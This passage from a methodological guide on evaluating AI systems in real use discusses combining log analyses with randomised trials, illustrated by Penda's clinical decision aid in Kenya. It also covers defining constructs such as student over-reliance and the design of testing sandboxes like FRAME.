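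Combining the two kinds of study was useful for voice, where their results differ. In an early sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers fired between three and ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. When the researchers assigned the mode at random, they found no clear evidence that voice users had more emotional conversations. An analyst with only the logs might have concluded that voice makes people emotional. Phang and colleagues infer instead that people looking for an emotional conversation choose voice. That is the most likely explanation, but nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and people may hold back when their topic and voice are assigned.

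Neither study can show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot, because the trial had no group that went without one. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less, and both changes might have happened anyway. The trial is also too small for researchers to learn much about the people of most concern. A tenth of 981 participants is 98, or about 11 in each of the nine combinations of voice and topic. The platform study has thousands of heavy users, but OpenAI knows little about their lives and couldn't tell whether a growing attachment came from the model or from, say, a divorce. Researchers could recruit heavy users from the platform, with their consent, and interview them or ask them to keep diaries.

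Participants received $100 each for finishing, about $98,000 in total. The platform data cost OpenAI almost nothing to collect, but an outside evaluator can't get it without the company's agreement.

### Observation inside a large trial

Health researchers have long faced the problem of a treatment that works in a trial and then goes unused. Bernet, Willens and Bauer (2013), in *Effectiveness-implementation hybrid designs*, describe the traditional approach as a series of separate steps, with a trial under controlled conditions first and studies in ordinary practice later. In 2012 Geoffrey Curran and colleagues proposed combining the questions in one study. *Reflections on 10 years of effectiveness-implementation hybrid studies* summarises their three types:

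- Type 1 mainly tests whether a treatment works, and gathers information on what helps or hinders its use.
- Type 2 tests the treatment and a way of getting people to use it, with equal weight on each.
- Type 3 mainly tests a way of getting people to use the treatment, such as training, and gathers information on whether the treatment works.

Anyone evaluating an AI tool has to make the same choice. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic assistant reduces errors needs type 1. If it already believes the assistant works and wants to know whether coaching gets doctors to use it, it needs type 3, and should randomise the coaching. *Brief cognitive behavioral therapy in primary care*, which describes a type 2 study, adds the condition that there should already be at least indirect evidence that the treatment works. For an AI tool, a scripted run can supply some of that evidence.

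Most of the cost is in the trial itself, so adding observers to one that is already planned is comparatively cheap. But trials tend to be slow. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* looked at 741 registered trials involving AI and found an average planned length of 11.3 months, long enough to span more than three generations of models. One trial in Sierra Leone was faster, testing an AI learning tool with over 1,700 maths pupils in eight weeks.

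Observation can also interfere with the trial. If the observers find a fault and the developer fixes it during the trial, later participants will use a different product from earlier ones.

### The AI consultation aid in Nairobi

Penda's second version of AI Consult shows both the benefit of this design and the interference. GPT-4o checked the notes in the background each time a clinician finished part of them. A green tick meant no concerns, a yellow bell offered advice, and a red pop-up appeared when the clinician had to acknowledge a warning before going on. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had it with 18,990 visits to 49 who didn't.

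Penda assigned clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who had learned from the tool would apply that learning to later patients. But visits to the same clinician resemble each other, so with this design 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians provide much less information than 40,000 independent visits would. Korom and colleagues accounted for this in a second analysis, which gave similar results for diagnosis and treatment.

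To measure errors, the researchers drew a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which clinicians had AI or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. About a quarter of the visits had two raters, for a total of about 7,050 ratings. If each rating took ten minutes, the work would have taken nearly 1,200 hours of physicians' time.

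The researchers also had two language models rate the notes. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with AI Consult.

| Type of error | Physicians' ratings, first month | Physicians' ratings, main period | GPT-4.1's ratings, main period | o3's ratings, main period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
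| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the treatment error rate fell by about 7 percentage points, from roughly 57% to 49%, or one fewer error for every 13.9 visits. The starting rate was so high partly because the standard was strict, and physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

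During the first month, a trial run for the roll-out, Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic. They found that the tool had become slow with so many clinicians using it at once, and its advice often arrived too late to be useful. This problem had not appeared in testing. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also learned that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, and coached them to write during the visit.

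AI Consult ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Penda could use the logs to compare how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, as if the clinicians with the tool weren't using it. Penda repaired the software, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate then fell to 20% in the group with AI and stayed at 40% in the other.

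Korom and colleagues credit this active roll-out with much of the tool's effect. The results are consistent with that, but the evidence is weaker than the evidence for the tool itself. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference in treatment errors between the first month and the main period, and for investigations the effect was no larger after the roll-out than before. The faster software, the coaching and the clinicians' growing experience also came at about the same time. To separate their effects, Penda would have had to give the coaching to randomly chosen clinics.

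### Better notes and healthier patients

The physicians in Nairobi rated notes, so a clinician could improve her score by treating patients better or by writing more about what she did. By the end, clinicians with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. For history and treatment, the language models' ratings showed a much larger improvement than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians whose notes a language model checks all day may learn to write notes that language models rate highly. The models' ratings agreed with the physicians' ratings more closely than the physicians' ratings agreed with each other, which shows that good agreement with experts doesn't rule out a bias in favour of one arm.

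Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, found a way to assess the notes separately from the care. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined a patient, wrote a plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided the treatment and rated both plans without knowing which was the revised one. The researchers also tested many patients for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

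The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The laboratory tests gave mixed results. The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and they picked those that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than chance.

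This is a good reason to have somebody see at least some of the patients, but it doesn't prove that the improvement in Nairobi was only on paper. The health workers in Kano had different training, used a different tool, and knew that someone else would treat the patient.

A later trial at Penda measured patient outcomes (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure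 were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a republished NPR story, reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw counts point in the opposite direction, with 102 failures with AI and 94 without, so a reader who sees only one of these results will get the wrong impression. The adjustment matters because patients were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the control arm, while another contributed 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients or record more failures, the raw totals are misleading and the adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, though the trial did not show a benefit by either measure.

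The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be an unusually large effect for a pop-up. A co-author told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At this trial's enrollment rate, recruiting that many would take more than three years.

The reviews nested inside the trial help explain its result. Six Kenyan family physicians read the notes from 2,000 visits and again rated those written with AI more highly, with 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan. This supports the earlier finding, which came from a study that OpenAI funded and whose raters it selected. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, but clinicians had fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the panel thought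 the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. Unlike the earlier study, this trial offered no incentives for using the tool. Part of the trouble was that clinicians didn't act on the advice, but an evaluator who had only the main result might conclude that the advice was useless.

### Staged evaluation for small organisations

Few small organisations can run a trial with a hundred clinicians, but they can do the cheap steps first and stop when one fails. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* describes such an approach, on which the Center, a development think tank, convened 30 experts. The playbook is for organisations that build AI tools in poorer countries, such as maths tutors and advice services for farmers. According to its introduction, *About this playbook*, the evaluation has four levels:

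1. Does the AI system perform as intended?
2. Does the product engage and retain users?
3. Does it change what users think, feel, know and do in a way that helps?
4. Do people with access to it end up better off?

A charity with a chatbot for farmers might begin with a scripted run of 500 real questions from farmers. If the answers are good, it can check its logs to see who comes back, then visit 15 farmers to find out what they do with the advice. It would consider a trial only if these steps went well. If the visits show that several farmers misread the dose of a pesticide, the charity can add questions about doses to the scripted run, change how the chatbot writes doses, and repeat the test. The playbook recommends going back to earlier levels in this way. The Center for Global Development argues that a single evaluation isn't enough when the model, the product and its users all keep changing.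 The Center later published case studies, introduced in *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools*, because organisations using the playbook had asked to see how others applied it.

Penda's history follows roughly the same order. It first audited 100 cases from the original version of AI Consult. Reviewers gave 85 of the answers a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 and found none harmful. Penda then learned from the logs that clinicians often didn't use the tool. It redesigned the tool, watched people use it, had physicians count errors, and then took part in a trial that measured patients' health. This took about a year and a half. If Penda had gone directly from the audit to the trial, it would have paid to test a version that clinicians ignored in four visits out of ten.

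The second level needs care, because a product can keep its users without helping them. In the ChatGPT study, the heaviest users also reported the most dependence. An organisation that treats frequent use as a success should therefore speak to some of its heaviest users before moving on.

When a small organisation reaches the trial stage, *AI RCTs Are Booming* suggests adding a group that gets the version the organisation could afford to offer everyone, such as one with a cheaper model. Otherwise the trial may show that an expensive product works, but not whether the affordable one does.

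### Matching the question to the design

| Question | Design | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Why do clinicians ignore advice that experts consider sound? | Large test, then observation | The first test misses the problem, so nobody looks for it |
| How common is something that observers saw a few users do? | Observation, then a count | The classifier counts something else |
| On which tasks do scripted scores give the wrong idea of how people will do? | Both at once on the same scenarios | Too few scenarios, and no explanation of the differences |
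| Does voice make people more emotional, or do emotional people choose voice? | Logs and a randomised trial in parallel | The trial has too few of the heaviest users |
| Does the tool help patients, and if not, where is the benefit lost? | Observation inside a randomised trial | The outcome is too rare, or raters judge the notes and not the care |
| Does coaching make people act on the tool's advice? | A trial that randomises the coaching, with observation inside it | Coached and uncoached staff work side by side and learn from each other |

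## Turning a concern into scenarios and a shared scoring sheet

Suppose a school tests a chatbot that writes and marks quizzes. In a scripted run, the chatbot marks 2% of correct answers as wrong, and observers report that 30% of students rely on it too much. Both figures may be right, but comparing them can't show whether the scripted run accurately reflected classroom use, because they measure different things, the chatbot's errors and the students' behavior.

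*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) offers a template that helps to spot such mismatches. In this template, every measurement gives the amount of a concept in instances from a population. In the school's scripted run, the amount is a percentage, the concept is wrong marking, the instances are marked answers, and the population is whatever set of quiz answers the programmer chose. If the students get easier questions than the script, the populations differ, and a lower error rate in the classroom may be due to the questions rather than the students. In the paper's example, a team testing a search chatbot for stereotyping will greatly overestimate how common stereotypes are in ordinary use if it samples from red teaming. The instances can differ too, since a coder who sees only the chatbot's reply may label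 it differently from one who also sees the question.

The two arms therefore need the same construct, defined in the same words, and the same scenarios (defined situations and tasks that people or scripts use to test a system). The main difference between the arms is then whether a person takes part.

### Defining the construct before measuring it

Teachers, parents and programmers don't all mean the same thing by "over-reliance". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes evaluating generative AI a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists have for over fifty years measured concepts like ideology and democracy, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute.

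Wallach and colleagues adapt a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, with a list of observable signs (indicators) and a rule for combining them. The instruments are the tools for measuring that concept, such as a scoring guide or a classifier, and the measurements are the resulting numbers.

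They complain that AI researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. Crowdworkers for StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, received only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so they had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counted as one. In a combined study, the observers and the programmer would each fill such gaps in their own way, and the two arms would end up measuring different things without anyone noticing.

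A written definition also lets more people object in time to change it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. An evaluator might define such text by patterns such as comparing a group to animals. Disabled people who read that definition might point out that it omits calling them "inspirational". They would find it much harder to spot the same omission in a classifier.

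An evaluator turns a worry into a countable behaviour in six steps. They gather people's concerns, name the construct, break it into parts, choose indicators for each part, write a scenario in which the behaviour can occur, and write yes-or-no criteria for scoring it.

### The CIRCLE procedure

In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) place these steps in a longer, six-stage procedure that they developed as part of the FRAME project. Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses.

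| Stage | What the evaluator does | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Asks people in the setting what matters to them and names it | Context brief |
| Identify | Chooses methods, scenarios and the data to collect | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Recruits participants and runs the tests | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Scores the traces and ties the results to the constructs | Findings synthesis report |
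| Learn | Explains the results to the people who have to act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Watches for changes once the system is in use | Continuous monitoring plan |

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes the first stage in detail, using the example of an imaginary rail company that wants software to rank job applicants. The evaluator interviews recruiters and managers, runs workshops and reads internal documents. A language model can search the documents and suggest topics, but the documents are often incomplete or out of date. People also seldom write down time pressure and informal workarounds, so somebody has to ask about them.

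The context brief then records who is involved, where in the work people make decisions, and what constrains them. It matches each concern to a construct and possible indicators. For example, productivity covers whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and over-reliance covers whether staff are losing skills. The brief also describes how the system might cause the feared outcome. At the rail company, recruiters with too many applications might accept the top-ranked candidates by default. Holmes and colleagues conclude that automated tests alone can't measure this kind of over-reliance, because it comes from the pressure of the work.

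Finally, the brief lists what nobody knows yet, such as how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records these overrides. If nobody does, the evaluator has to start recording them before she can use them as an indicator.

In the second stage, the evaluator decides which parts of the construct she can observe, designs tasks that bring them out, and specifies what to record. Schwartz and colleagues discuss scoring rubrics mainly under the fourth stage, after the tests. But she needs at least a draft rubric in the second stage, because the criteria determine what the software has to record. If she writes the criteria only after reading the traces, she may also unintentionally fit them to the results.

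CIRCLE's stages are sensible, but there is little evidence for them. The cases that illustrate the method are imaginary, and none shows that evaluators who follow it predict real outcomes better than those who don't.

### Over-reliance in a hypothetical classroom

In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas work through the second stage for a hypothetical high school. The school has a chatbot that writes quizzes and study materials for 14- to 16-year-olds in English classes, and a second tool that produces study and marking materials for science teachers. School leaders, teachers, students and the community have been consulted, and their main concern is over-reliance, defined as "offloading cognitive agency to the AI chatbot".

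No observer can see cognitive agency, so Briggs and colleagues break the construct into parts. For the student tool they set out two, delegating routine tasks and seeking validation instead of using one's own judgement. Each has its own task, which takes 10 to 15 minutes:

- **Delegating routine tasks:** The student takes an AI-generated quiz on terms from narrative writing that the class has already covered.
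- **Seeking validation:** The student takes a grammar and vocabulary quiz, and the chatbot gives feedback on the answers.

The evaluators keep the quiz, the student's answers, the chatbot's feedback and every message between the student and the chatbot. They don't help the student, and they can reset the chatbot between tasks so earlier messages don't affect later ones.

The evaluators also write questions about each session and turn them into statements that a coder can mark as true or false. One of these is "the student inquired via subsequent prompts whether their answers were correct". It's easy to score but hard to interpret, because a student who asks once about an answer she is unsure of is being careful, while one who asks after every question may have stopped thinking. Briggs and colleagues recognise both cases, but a mark of "true" alone doesn't distinguish them.

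A better criterion is what the student does when the chatbot is wrong. The chatbot may make too few errors on its own to measure this, so the evaluator can plant one in each quiz and tell the students afterwards which marking was wrong.

Tiffany Li and her team at the Stevens Institute of Technology did this with real learners, as Stevens News reports in *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific errors, and recruited 177 college students and adult learners. Participants could check its answers in an online textbook or a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some may have noticed an error and not reported it, so the reporting rate alone doesn't show how many were misled. But people who encountered errors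 got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none, so the errors hurt their performance.

### Scoring one trace

Briggs and colleagues don't score a trace, so the following example is made up. In question 3, a student has to complete "The dog wagged ___ tail" and correctly writes "its". The chatbot then gives a planted wrong answer, "it's". She types "ok next". Her class notes stay closed, and the screen recording shows no other window. In question 8, she has to complete "The company changed ___ name" and writes "it's".

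| Criterion | This student | Scripted run |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot marked a correct answer as wrong | Yes (planted) | Yes or no |
| The student questioned the wrong marking | No | Doesn't apply |
| The student checked another source before going on | No | Doesn't apply |
| The student repeated the chatbot's mistake later | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| The student disputed a correct marking | No | Doesn't apply |
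| The chatbot withdrew the wrong marking when challenged | Doesn't apply, as she didn't challenge it | Yes or no, if the script challenges it |

The evaluator also needs a rule for combining the criteria. She might count a trace as over-reliance if the student neither questioned the wrong marking nor checked another source. This trace would count, and the student's answer to question 8 suggests she believed the chatbot. But some students would have got question 8 wrong anyway, so the evaluator needs a comparison group whose chatbot marks question 3 correctly, as in Li's study.

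The scoring sheet includes the criterion about disputing correct markings because a student who argued with every marking would otherwise look ideal. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A study therefore has to present both correct and incorrect advice to tell the two apart.

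Some evidence suggests that yes-or-no criteria work better than rating scales. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) compared the two for scoring chatbot answers about conditions such as diabetes and obesity. Raters agreed more on yes-or-no criteria, but the full list was too long for people to use. Once the researchers filtered out the criteria that weren't relevant to a given answer, scoring took about half as long as with rating scales. Those raters were judging written answers, though, and coders may find it harder to agree on whether a student who glanced at her notes was checking the answer.

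### The same scenario as a scripted run

To run the quiz by script, a programmer stores the ten questions and a set of answers, ideally ones that real students typed, including their spelling mistakes. The script sends the answers to the chatbot a thousand times and records how it marks them. Whenever the chatbot marks a correct answer as wrong, the script can reply "I think I was right" and record whether the chatbot changes its marking.

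This produces a precise error rate, which the evaluator can compare with the rate in the classroom. She has to exclude the planted errors from the comparison, because she chose how many there would be.

A scripted test leaves out the student's behaviour. A script has no belief to change and no class notes to ignore, so it can't accept a wrong answer without checking it. The programmer could make it reply "ok next" to every marking, but the acceptance rate would then be 100% because she wrote it that way. A simulated user might accept some markings and object to others, but the evaluator would still need real students to find out whether it accepts them as often as students do.

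Scripts can test how readily a chatbot does students' work for them. Briggs and colleagues propose a one-day red-teaming workshop in which teachers, students and staff try to get a chatbot to do this, with requests such as "Just write the final essay answer for me". They record whether the chatbot complies at once or asks for an outline first. A script could send the same requests in hundreds of wordings. These tests measure how easy the chatbot makes it for students to over-rely on it. The scoring sheet needs a separate name for this, because a chatbot that writes whole essays on request does no harm of this kind if students never ask it to.

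Under the FRAME plan in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, people and an LLM judge would label traces from both arms with the same rubrics. The four resulting sets of labels help locate the source of a disagreement. If the judge and the human coders also differ on the scripted runs, the scoring is probably the cause, since judges make errors of their own. Some of FRAME's categories still apply to only one arm, because scripted runs have no users who get frustrated and abandon the tool.

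### Criteria that a script meets automatically

Some seemingly neutral criteria favour the automated arm. "The session reached question ten" is always true of a script that sends ten answers, whereas a student may leave after six. "The message contained the full question" is true whenever the programmer pasted it in. If the scoring sheet adds such items to a total, the scripted run will score higher than the classroom even when the chatbot behaves the same way in both.

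If a criterion has the same result in every scripted trace, the cause may be either the chatbot or the script. The evaluator can check which by scoring five or ten pilot traces from each arm before she finalizes the sheet. A criterion that a script meets by design can stay on the sheet to describe the sessions, but it doesn't belong in the comparison.

### Indicators that are merely easy to log

A student who sends a chatbot many messages might be arguing with it or asking it to do everything, and the message count alone doesn't show which. Evaluators are tempted to use message counts and session lengths as indicators because chatbot software records them automatically. Waters warns in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that a poorly chosen proxy can lead people to optimise for the wrong outcome.

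Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) shows how much conversation logs can leave out. It lists 24 behaviours that make up skilled use of AI, but only 11 were observable in the 9,830 conversations it studied. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in one's work, happen outside these conversations, and Anthropic calls them arguably some of the most consequential. Behaviour that the logs only partly capture can also be misread. Users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often in conversations where the chatbot produced code, documents or similar outputs. They may have trusted polished work too much, or they may have tested the code in another window.

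Questionnaires are another easy source, but a poor one for over-reliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and people may not notice their own behaviour. Participants in the survey behind *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) didn't report a strong sense of dependence, although other studies had linked heavy chatbot use to weaker performance.

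An evaluator can quickly check her indicators by writing two short imaginary traces, one of a careful student and one of a student who over-relies on the AI. If an indicator has the same value in both, it doesn't measure the construct. She should also be suspicious if every indicator on her sheet comes from data the software already collects.

### People who disagree about over-reliance

Researchers have not settled on what it means to rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on whether people do so and found three different views. Ten studies used one, ten used another, and two used the third.

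Teachers and students may not share a view either. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) compared what the two groups wrote on Reddit. Teachers mentioned AI harming learning more often than students did (55.2% against 39.7%), but they also mentioned it helping more often (32.2% against 12.8%). People who post on Reddit aren't typical, and the figures concern learning in general. Still, they suggest that an evaluator who asks only teachers will get a different list of concerns from one who asks only students.

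The definition of over-reliance can decide the result. Suppose 200 students each meet one planted error. Fifty question it or check another source. The other 150 move on, and 110 of those repeat the mistake later. A teacher who thinks students should always check would count all 150, or 75%. A student might count only the 110 who repeated the mistake, or 55%, on the grounds that moving on is harmless unless you believe the chatbot. If the school has decided to withdraw the chatbot when more than 60% of students over-rely on it, it would withdraw it under the teacher's definition but keep it under the student's.

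Better coding can't resolve this, because the coders may agree perfectly about what each student did. The school has to choose a definition before it sees the data, or ask for both figures. Words such as "excessive" or "appropriate" in a scoring sheet are a sign that the school has left this choice to the coders.

The difficulty is greater when a task has no right answer. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) points out that experiments on reliance assume there is one, but teachers' tasks often have none. In *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, Hossain and Nawmi (2026) make a similar point about essays, where nobody can mark a chatbot's suggestion as simply correct. They distinguish four types of reliance. In strategic reliance, students plan how to use the tool and evaluate what it produces. In instrumental reliance, they delegate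 surface tasks, and in dependent reliance, they hand over the thinking as well. In dialogic reliance, they develop ideas in conversation with the chatbot. When Hossain and Nawmi tested a questionnaire for the four types on 382 undergraduates, critical evaluation emerged as a separate factor.

The types could help an observer decide what to look for in a writing task, but a questionnaire relies on what students report about themselves. The quiz is easier to score because it has an answer key, but a school that mostly uses the chatbot for essays would learn little from it.

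### What careful definition costs

Wallach and colleagues expect the objection that evaluators have no time or money for this. They reply that using their framework doesn't require consulting social scientists, though doing so is probably a good idea when the results will inform high-stakes decisions. They agree that persuading AI researchers to adopt it will take a lot of work, but say that any other way of changing current practice would too. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their template doesn't help anyone choose what to measure or decide what to do about the result. Schwartz and colleagues address both questions, but admit that their procedure is slower and more expensive than automated tests and may be too much for many teams to carry out alone.

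For one construct in one school, this work could take a modest amount of people's time, about 44 hours. Eight one-hour interviews take 16 hours, counting both the interviewer and the person interviewed. A three-hour workshop for six people takes 18 hours. If two coders then try out the sheet on 20 traces of 15 minutes each, working at the speed of the recording, that adds 10 hours. A school that only wants to know whether the chatbot marks grammar correctly can skip all of this and use an answer key.

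Schwartz and colleagues hope to reduce this work with shared libraries of ready-made constructs. An evaluator would still have to check the definition in her own setting. Wallach and colleagues insist on this because a measure that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. For example, the criterion "the student checked another source" works for a grammar quiz at home but is useless in an exam where students aren't allowed notes.

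## Building the sandbox

Once the scenarios and scoring sheet are ready, the evaluator needs a sandbox, a setting where people can use the system realistically without being harmed by a wrong answer. Security engineers and regulators use the word for other things, so a company that already has a "sandbox" may still lack what it needs for a user study.

### Security, regulatory and testing sandboxes

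In computer security, a sandbox limits which files, networks and other resources a program can reach. A developer might put an AI agent in one so that a mistaken command deletes a copy of the customer database instead of the original. The sandbox protects the original even if no customer ever uses the agent, but the developer may learn nothing about how customers would use it.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial technology in 2016, using an idea that the government's chief scientific adviser had borrowed from clinical trials of medicines. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes the EU's version for AI. A company and a national authority agree on a plan, and the company develops and tests its system under the authority's supervision for a limited time before selling it. Participation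 is voluntary. The authority helps the company comply with the law but can't relax the law for it, and completing the programme doesn't create a presumption that the system complies.

A technical platform with many controls is easy to confuse with a regulatory sandbox. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe a shared platform for AI experiments that they built at Tampere University, using requirements from three companies. It controls who may use which AI service, routes requests to someone who can approve them, and logs what people do. Waseem and colleagues stress that this doesn't make it a regulatory sandbox, because no authority supervises the experiments under an agreed plan. The platform would also need scenarios and participants before it could show how people use an AI system.

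*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a testing sandbox as a controlled, instrumented environment that keeps risk within bounds and has explicit ways to isolate, monitor, intervene and keep evidence. It breaks the sandbox into eight parts and illustrates them with a warehouse robot. The same parts make a useful checklist for a chatbot sandbox.

| Part | In a sandbox for a health chatbot |
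|---|---|
| System under test | The chatbot with its filters and search tools, at a recorded version |
| Environment | Written cases, a fictional surgery with opening hours, a web browser |
| Boundary | No link to real appointments or to participants' medical records |
| Inputs the evaluator controls | The symptoms in each case, any planted errors |
| Monitoring | Logs of messages, clicks and time, with a screen recording |
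| Intervention | A researcher who can end a session if a participant describes an emergency of their own |
| Evidence kept | Traces, software versions, the scoring sheet, notes on interrupted sessions |
| Remaining risk | A participant may remember the planted advice, and nobody in the study is really ill |

Singh and colleagues add a rule for reading the results: a claim is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. Five thousand well-recorded sessions with people under 40 don't support a claim about pensioners. Even a complete trace can't support a claim about the version on sale if the log omits the chatbot's version. This strict rule stops an evaluator from making up for one missing kind of evidence by collecting more of another.

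### FRAME's panels and scripted runs

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) is designing a testing sandbox for many organisations to share. It grew out of a working group that the organisation Humane Intelligence started in 2024, and it is based at the Center for Responsible AI at Virginia State University. Reva Schwartz and Gabriella Waters set out the design in *Real-World AI Evaluation* in March 2026. They want to centralise the work because recruiting, verifying and running large panels of participants takes more resources than most organisations have.

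Each scenario runs in two groups of sessions. In the first, remote participants work through it with a commercial AI system, using the system as they normally would. FRAME intends to run these sessions with thousands of people. In the second, a script gives the system the same scenario with no person involved.

In the paper's transport example, a company wants to know which parts of a dispatcher's job it can leave to an AI system: choosing routes, handling exceptions, or notifying customers. The company and FRAME's members would write scenarios for each task. If the system produced usable customer notices for both the script and the participants, but participants kept overriding its routes, the company might automate the notices and leave dispatchers in charge of routing.

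Schwartz and Waters expect the scripted runs to reveal the model's ideal performance, but this holds only if the script uses the system as well as its best users do. *ChatBench* showed that people sometimes do better with a model than the model does alone, so a scripted score isn't necessarily an upper limit.

### Participants as reporters

FRAME asks people to report what happened when they used an AI system, whereas many AI evaluations ask them to read two answers and pick the better one. Participants annotate their own sessions on the same form, which covers how they phrased requests, when they were confused, and when they gave up or switched tools. For example, a participant might write that she reworded her request twice, copied part of the second answer, and then gave up and looked the rest up herself.

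Participants' notes give the evaluator information that no log contains, but people can't report what they didn't notice. Someone who believed a wrong answer will report that the session went well. FRAME therefore also logs whether participants used or ignored the AI, how many steps they took, whether they overrode its recommendations, and whether they went back to their old way of working. If a participant wrote "no problems" but the log shows that she accepted a planted error, the evaluator can record a missed error instead of the success that her notes alone would suggest.

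Writing notes may also change how participants behave, since a person who has to record every moment of confusion will probably read more carefully. An evaluator can test this by asking a randomly chosen fifth of participants to write nothing until the end, then comparing how many errors each group catches on average.

The sandbox scores the AI system, not the participants, and FRAME doesn't identify individuals. But FRAME is also meant to track how habits develop over repeated sessions, so it needs a way to link each person's sessions. A random code for each participant would be enough, with the list of names held by someone who doesn't see the traces.

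### Measuring user entropy

Waters coined the term "user entropy" for the variation in how people express needs, interpret answers and fit a system into their work. *Real-World AI Evaluation* pairs it with the model's randomness, which can produce different answers to the same message. FRAME is meant to measure variation between users, which benchmark designers usually treat as noise and try to remove. Entropy has a precise formula in information theory, but the paper uses the word only as a description.

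An evaluator can still separate the two sources of variation by sending each participant's message to the model many times. Suppose half of users tell the health chatbot how long they have had a symptom, and they get sound advice 90% of the time. The other half leave this out and get sound advice 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so the variance of this yes-or-no result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each group's rate is 0.2 from the average, so the difference between users contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The model's randomness contributes the remaining 0.17.

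Users' wording thus explains only 19% of the variance, but it is the part that shows the developer what to fix, because the chatbot could ask how long the symptom has lasted. If every message in a scripted run mentioned the duration, the result would be 90% and the problem would be hidden, as it is in the 70% average. The evaluator should therefore report results for each way of using the system, as well as the overall figure.

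FRAME plans to turn its accumulated traces into "community models", which summarise how people used a system in a given setting. Organisations could use these models to test policies and compare systems. FRAME also plans to simulate users, calibrating the simulations on observed behaviour.

### Recreated workplaces

FRAME's members work with people in the sector to map their workflows and constraints, then recreate the workplace with proxy scenarios and suitable participants, such as credentialed nurses or civil servants. The sandbox doesn't connect to an organisation's internal data, so a hospital could learn how nurses use a note-writing tool without giving FRAME any patient records.

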